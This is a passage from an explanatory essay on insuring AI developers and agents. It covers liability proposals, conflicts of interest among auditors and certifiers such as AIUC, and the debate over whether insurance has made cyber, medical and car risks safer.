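Other proposals could change what developers are liable for, and so what insurers would cover. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue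 developers. A failed California bill would instead have protected developers from liability if they met an approved organisation's standards. Such protection would make developers cheaper to insure but would not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely.

Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill in October. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation, none of which is an insurance requirement: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

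Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says companies should be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", in proportion to their fault. He says complying with AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits, though he doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety. His position leaves insurers more liability to cover than a legal shield would, but it fits poorly with strict liability or with making careful developers pay for a rival's catastrophe.

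Any of these plans could struggle to become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, says that members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but that a bill could be vetoed by an administration that prefers light regulation.

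If Congress adopted Amodei's principles, auditors and embedded evaluators would collect much of the evidence a catastrophe insurer would want. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether insurers could see it.

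## Can insurers trust the tests, and does insurance make AI safer?

An insurer still has to decide how much to trust an auditor's findings. The company under test usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies could choose which agency rated their securities, which put competing agencies under pressure to give good ratings.

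An AI company can also choose among standards. Trout and colleagues compare how four of them deal with false outputs. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether an answer has a source. NIST's risk management framework recommends ways to measure and reduce the problem, but it is voluntary and offers no certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI has only a general control on checking outputs, and ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, doesn't mention false outputs. A company whose chatbot often invents facts could choose ISO 42001 certification, and an underwriter would need to know that the standard doesn't address this problem.

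### When the tester also sells the insurance

AIUC writes a standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. One advantage is that applicants can choose among accredited auditors but can't shop for an easier set of test attacks, because AIUC runs those itself. But AIUC loses an insurance sale whenever an applicant fails. Its staff also help companies fix gaps in their safeguards, so when AIUC later reviews the evidence, it is partly reviewing its own advice.

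The conflict of interest also affects published comparisons of standards. Trout and colleagues disclose that three of them, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They say they judged all four standards on the same criteria, and that other co-authors checked the comparison for fairness. They still describe AIUC-1 as the only one that requires certain scores in performance tests. This description looks too generous, because AIUC-1's published testing requirements set no pass mark.

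AIUC responds to such worries by arguing that whoever pays the claims wants accurate tests. Trout and colleagues make the same argument about insurers in general, because an insurer bears the cost of a bad decision while a testing firm has little money at stake in the risks it assesses.

This argument works well for a company that pays its own claims, but AIUC relies on another insurer's money, and its own share of the losses is unclear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller earns a 25% commission on a $100,000 premium and bears 10% of the claims. An applicant with expected claims of $120,000 passes a lenient test. The seller keeps its $25,000 commission and expects to pay $12,000 in claims, for a gain of $13,000. The insurer behind it expects to lose $33,000. The seller would lose money on this policy only if it bore more than about 21% of the claims.

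Reputation gives the seller a longer-term reason to be accurate. An insurer that loses enough money on these policies will stop backing them, leaving the seller with nothing to sell. But liability claims can take years to settle, and a young company may care more about growing quickly than about losses the insurer will discover years later. The insurer can protect itself by paying a different firm to repeat a sample of the tests, or by tying part of the seller's commission to later claims.

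The backer may not bear the whole loss either. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers pass half of their premiums to reinsurers. They criticise reinsurers that tolerate lax underwriting and want them to insist on minimum requirements.

### Reasons not to test

Even an accurate test can hurt the company that runs it, because it can produce findings the company must disclose. Suppose a software company's red team finds that its agent leaks customer data in one attack out of 200. If the insurance application asks about known weaknesses, the company has to report this, and hiding it could let the insurer refuse a later claim. If a customer sues over a leak, the customer's lawyers can demand the report and argue that the company knew about the weakness.

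Insurance can make this worse. Suppose the fault would cause $100,000 of expected losses, of which the company would pay only $10,000, and reporting it would add $30,000 to the premium even after a repair. The company is better off not looking, even though finding the fault would prevent far more than $30,000 of losses. The insurer could change this by requiring the test from every applicant, or by promising not to charge more for faults that a company reports and fixes.

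Skipping tests is also risky, because a court may consider it negligent to release an untested agent. But this risk mostly gives a company a reason to run the tests its competitors run, and little reason to look harder for faults.

In cyber insurance, lawyers have limited what investigators write down. Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, are sceptical that insurers can make AI safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they explain that insurers supply lawyers to oversee investigations after a breach. These lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, in case it comes up in a lawsuit. Trout disagrees with them about much else but describes the same problem in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He says the lawyers sometimes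 stop forensics firms from sharing their findings even with the breached company.

Lawsuits are expensive enough to explain this caution. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study in which breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach.

The missing records also make it harder to price insurance. An insurer with 500 ransomware claims could compare its payouts to victims with and without good backups. If the files don't show who had good backups, the insurer can't tell how large a discount to give for them. Insurers that cover AI would have the same problem if lawyers kept an AI agent's logs and test results out of the claim file.

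Trout thinks the only real remedy is government policy, and says breach notification laws have made it harder for companies to hide damaging incidents. Trout and colleagues also want governments to adjust the rules on what evidence companies must hand over in lawsuits, so that companies have less reason to destroy it. Similarly, American law already bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a plane crash as evidence in a suit for damages. A similar rule for AI tests would encourage companies to look for faults, but would also make it harder for an injured person to prove negligence.

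### Schwarcz and Wolff against Trout

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurance would make AI much safer, even if the tests were accurate and insurers saw all the results, because people once had similar hopes for cyber insurance. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Many people expected insurers to learn from claims which security measures worked, then offer discounts to customers that adopted them.

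According to Schwarcz and Wolff, this didn't happen. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), but not that it had forgotten to enable it on some old accounts. Most insurers lacked the expertise for thorough checks. Brokers and customers also wanted light assessments, so an insurer that asked for more could lose business. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and sector, so investing in security did little to lower a company's premium.

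Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same outcome for AI insurance, partly because experts agree even less about which AI safeguards work. They make exceptions for risks with good data, such as self-driving car crashes, and for narrow performance guarantees. For the rest, they want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests directly.

Trout, who had joined AIUC by the time he wrote his reply, argues that the lack of past losses matters less than it seems. Testers can attack a working AI system quite cheaply, which they can't do with a nuclear power station. He also thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication.

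He argues more generally that insurance can help when companies would otherwise take too little care. A homeowner who fireproofs her house also protects her neighbours. She has no financial reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Similarly, an AI developer pays the full cost of its safety research while its competitors share the benefits, so it will tend to do too little. An insurer that covered several developers would gain more from the same research.

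Trout adds, much less convincingly, that even crude premiums could slow a race between developers, because premiums rise with the size of the business. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout suggests that insurers might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover that includes catastrophes. At 10%, a $300 million policy would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic, which has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, would hardly slow down to save that much. The policy's conditions could influence developers more than its price.

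Trout says insurers work harder to reduce harm when they have a few large customers, because inspecting one company with a $500 million policy is much cheaper than inspecting 5,000 companies with $100,000 policies. Competition can weaken their efforts, since a customer that one insurer has helped become safer can switch to a cheaper rival that did none of the work. Insurers also reduce harm more when the law makes liability clear. Otherwise, a liability insurer may find it cheaper to make its customers harder to sue than to make them safer. Trout cites research that found insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits.

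Under these conditions, Trout would expect fairly little from the kind of market Schwarcz and Wolff describe. He places most of his hope in a specialised insurer for frontier developers, ideally a mutual, but none exists yet. The market for insuring AI agents in 2026 looks more like the one that worries Schwarcz and Wolff, with several competing sellers and low coverage limits. Some sellers, including AIUC and Munich Re, test more thoroughly than Schwarcz and Wolff predicted, but others still price AI cover by revenue and headcount.

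An insurer can also reduce its losses by refusing to cover AI at all. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". An exclusion may discourage a business from using AI, but it gives no guidance on how to use AI safely.

### Do insurers reduce losses?

The two sides draw different lessons from insurance history. Judging between them requires knowing whether past insurers made their customers safer or only chose customers who were already safer.

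Trout and colleagues compare loss ratios from the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The quarter of groups with the lowest ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of groups grew from 53 to 74 percentage points during the ransomware surge, and they also take this as a sign that good underwriting prevents losses.

These figures are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. Even if insurers differed only in luck, some would have lower loss ratios than others in any year. If 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 22 points, the average gap between the best five and the worst five would be about 53 points. The gap could also widen without any difference in skill. If ransomware raised every insurer's claims by 40% and premiums stayed the same, a gap of 53 points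 would grow to 74.

Knowing whether the same insurers do well every year would be more informative. An insurer in the best quarter one year would have a one-in-four chance of being there again the next year by luck alone. Trout and colleagues mention Beazley and Corvus, two cyber insurers that offer sophisticated help with security and report low loss ratios. These examples support their case, but a low ratio can also come from high prices. An insurer that pays $600,000 in claims on $1 million of premiums has a loss ratio of 60%. If it charged $1.5 million for the same policies, its ratio would fall to 40% even though it had prevented no additional attacks.

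A survey of German businesses looks at losses instead. Trout and colleagues report its finding that insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Relative to the whole economy, then, insured losses roughly halved. (The figures come from a report by Allianz, which sells cyber insurance.)

Insurers could have produced the same result by becoming choosier. Suppose half of insured companies lose €10,000 a year each and the other half lose €30,000, for an average of €20,000. If insurers stopped covering the second half, the average insured loss would fall to €10,000, though no company had become safer. To measure the effect of insurance itself, researchers could follow the same companies before and after they bought it, or compare companies that insurers narrowly accepted with ones they narrowly refused.

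The evidence from anaesthesia is better because the Closed Claims Project provides a plausible explanation of how insurers improved safety. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted the project's safer practices then paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

It is unclear how much of that tenfold fall insurers caused. The project began in the mid-1980s, around when blood-oxygen monitors came into wide use. Hospitals would have bought some of these monitors anyway, though discounts probably sped up adoption. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%, but it would have fallen just as much if the number of these claims had stayed at, say, 56 while other claims rose from 44 to 119.

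Car crash ratings are another promising case. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. People in rollovers were 27% less likely to be seriously injured or killed in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in cars from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted. The government also tightened its rules on roof strength during this period, so the ratings probably account for only part of the improvement.

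The crash ratings are evidence that insurers can improve a product by jointly paying for public tests. They don't show that insurance makes policyholders more careful, because car roofs didn't become stronger as a result of drivers buying policies.

Trout cites a study that comes closer to separating the two explanations. American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving for a possible discount tended to be safer already, and they became 30% safer still after accepting monitoring. An AI insurer couldn't assume such a large effect, because a driver can slow down immediately, while a company may need months to redesign its agent.

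Other research has found that insurance can increase harm. Trout cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made it worse, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced it. This fits his view that insurers try hardest when one loss could be very large. But he concedes that few studies are strong enough to show whether buying insurance leads cautious or overconfident customers to reduce their losses.

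An AI insurer could produce better evidence by offering monitoring and a discount to a randomly chosen half of its customers, then comparing the two groups' losses. Until one does, the case that insurance makes AI safer is strongest where insurers watch customers closely or pay for shared research. The case is much weaker if all that changes is that more companies buy policies.

### Making testers more independent

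One proposal is accreditation, in which an outside body checks that a testing firm is competent. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in the UK sell AI assurance services, and say that few if any are certified by the national accreditation service. Accreditation could remove incompetent firms, but a competent auditor can still be lenient with a customer who pays its fees.

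AVERI, a nonprofit institute that works on audits of frontier developers, was founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. It has proposed four "AI assurance levels", from short audits of a particular system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An underwriter would learn much more from these levels than from the word "passed". Four people from AVERI helped write Trout and colleagues' report.

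Legislators are more interested in independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a state would license to certify AI developers. Weil reports that Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 setting up a pilot with up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia is studying the idea. Supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than government agencies do and can update their standards faster.

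Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Supporters reply that the state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but he points out that officials would need a lot of expertise to spot leniency, and the scheme was proposed because they lack it. Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their products. Weil thinks that arrangement works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. An AI model that carries out a cyberattack, however, might harm a company that never used it.

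Weil would rather make insurance compulsory and have insurers do the verifying. Insurers could hire the same specialists, who would then work for a company that loses money if they are wrong. This gives a better incentive to be right about losses an insurer can afford to pay, but Weil accepts that it does not do so for an extreme catastrophe.

Competition between insurers could weaken the incentive even when losses are smaller. Trout and colleagues warn that underwriters struggle to insist on good risk management when insurers compete hard for customers. They think the ransomware surge might have been less severe if cyber insurers had been able to insist on multi-factor authentication earlier.

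Insurers could avoid some of these problems by paying for tests together, as they do for crash ratings. A car maker can't choose a more lenient crash tester, and the institute that runs the tests doesn't depend on the car maker's fees. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar research body for AI. It would work best for models and agents that anybody can buy, just as the institute can buy cars from dealers. An AI tester can't buy access to a bank's internal agent or an unreleased model. For those, an insurer can ask for the full audit report before offering cover, and should be wary of a company that will share only a summary.
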